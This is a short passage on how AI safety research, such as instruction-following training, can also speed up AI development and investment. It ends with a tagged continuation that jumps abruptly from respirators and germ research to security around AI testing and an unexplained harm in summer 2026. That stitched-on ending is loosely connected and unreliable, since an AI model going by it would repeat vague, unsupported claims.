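Successful safety research can also speed up AI development. Methods for training models to follow instructions came partly from people who wanted to make AI safer, and these methods helped turn language models into products that millions of people use. The net effect on risk is hard to judge, because a model that follows instructions is safer in some ways but also attracts more investment.

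Respirators and cleaner air carry almost none of the risks of research on dangerous germs, which is another reason to buy them before funding more of it. For AI, the closest equivalent may be better security around testing. It would have prevented much of the harm in the summer of 2026, and it is useful whether or not anyone solves alignment.
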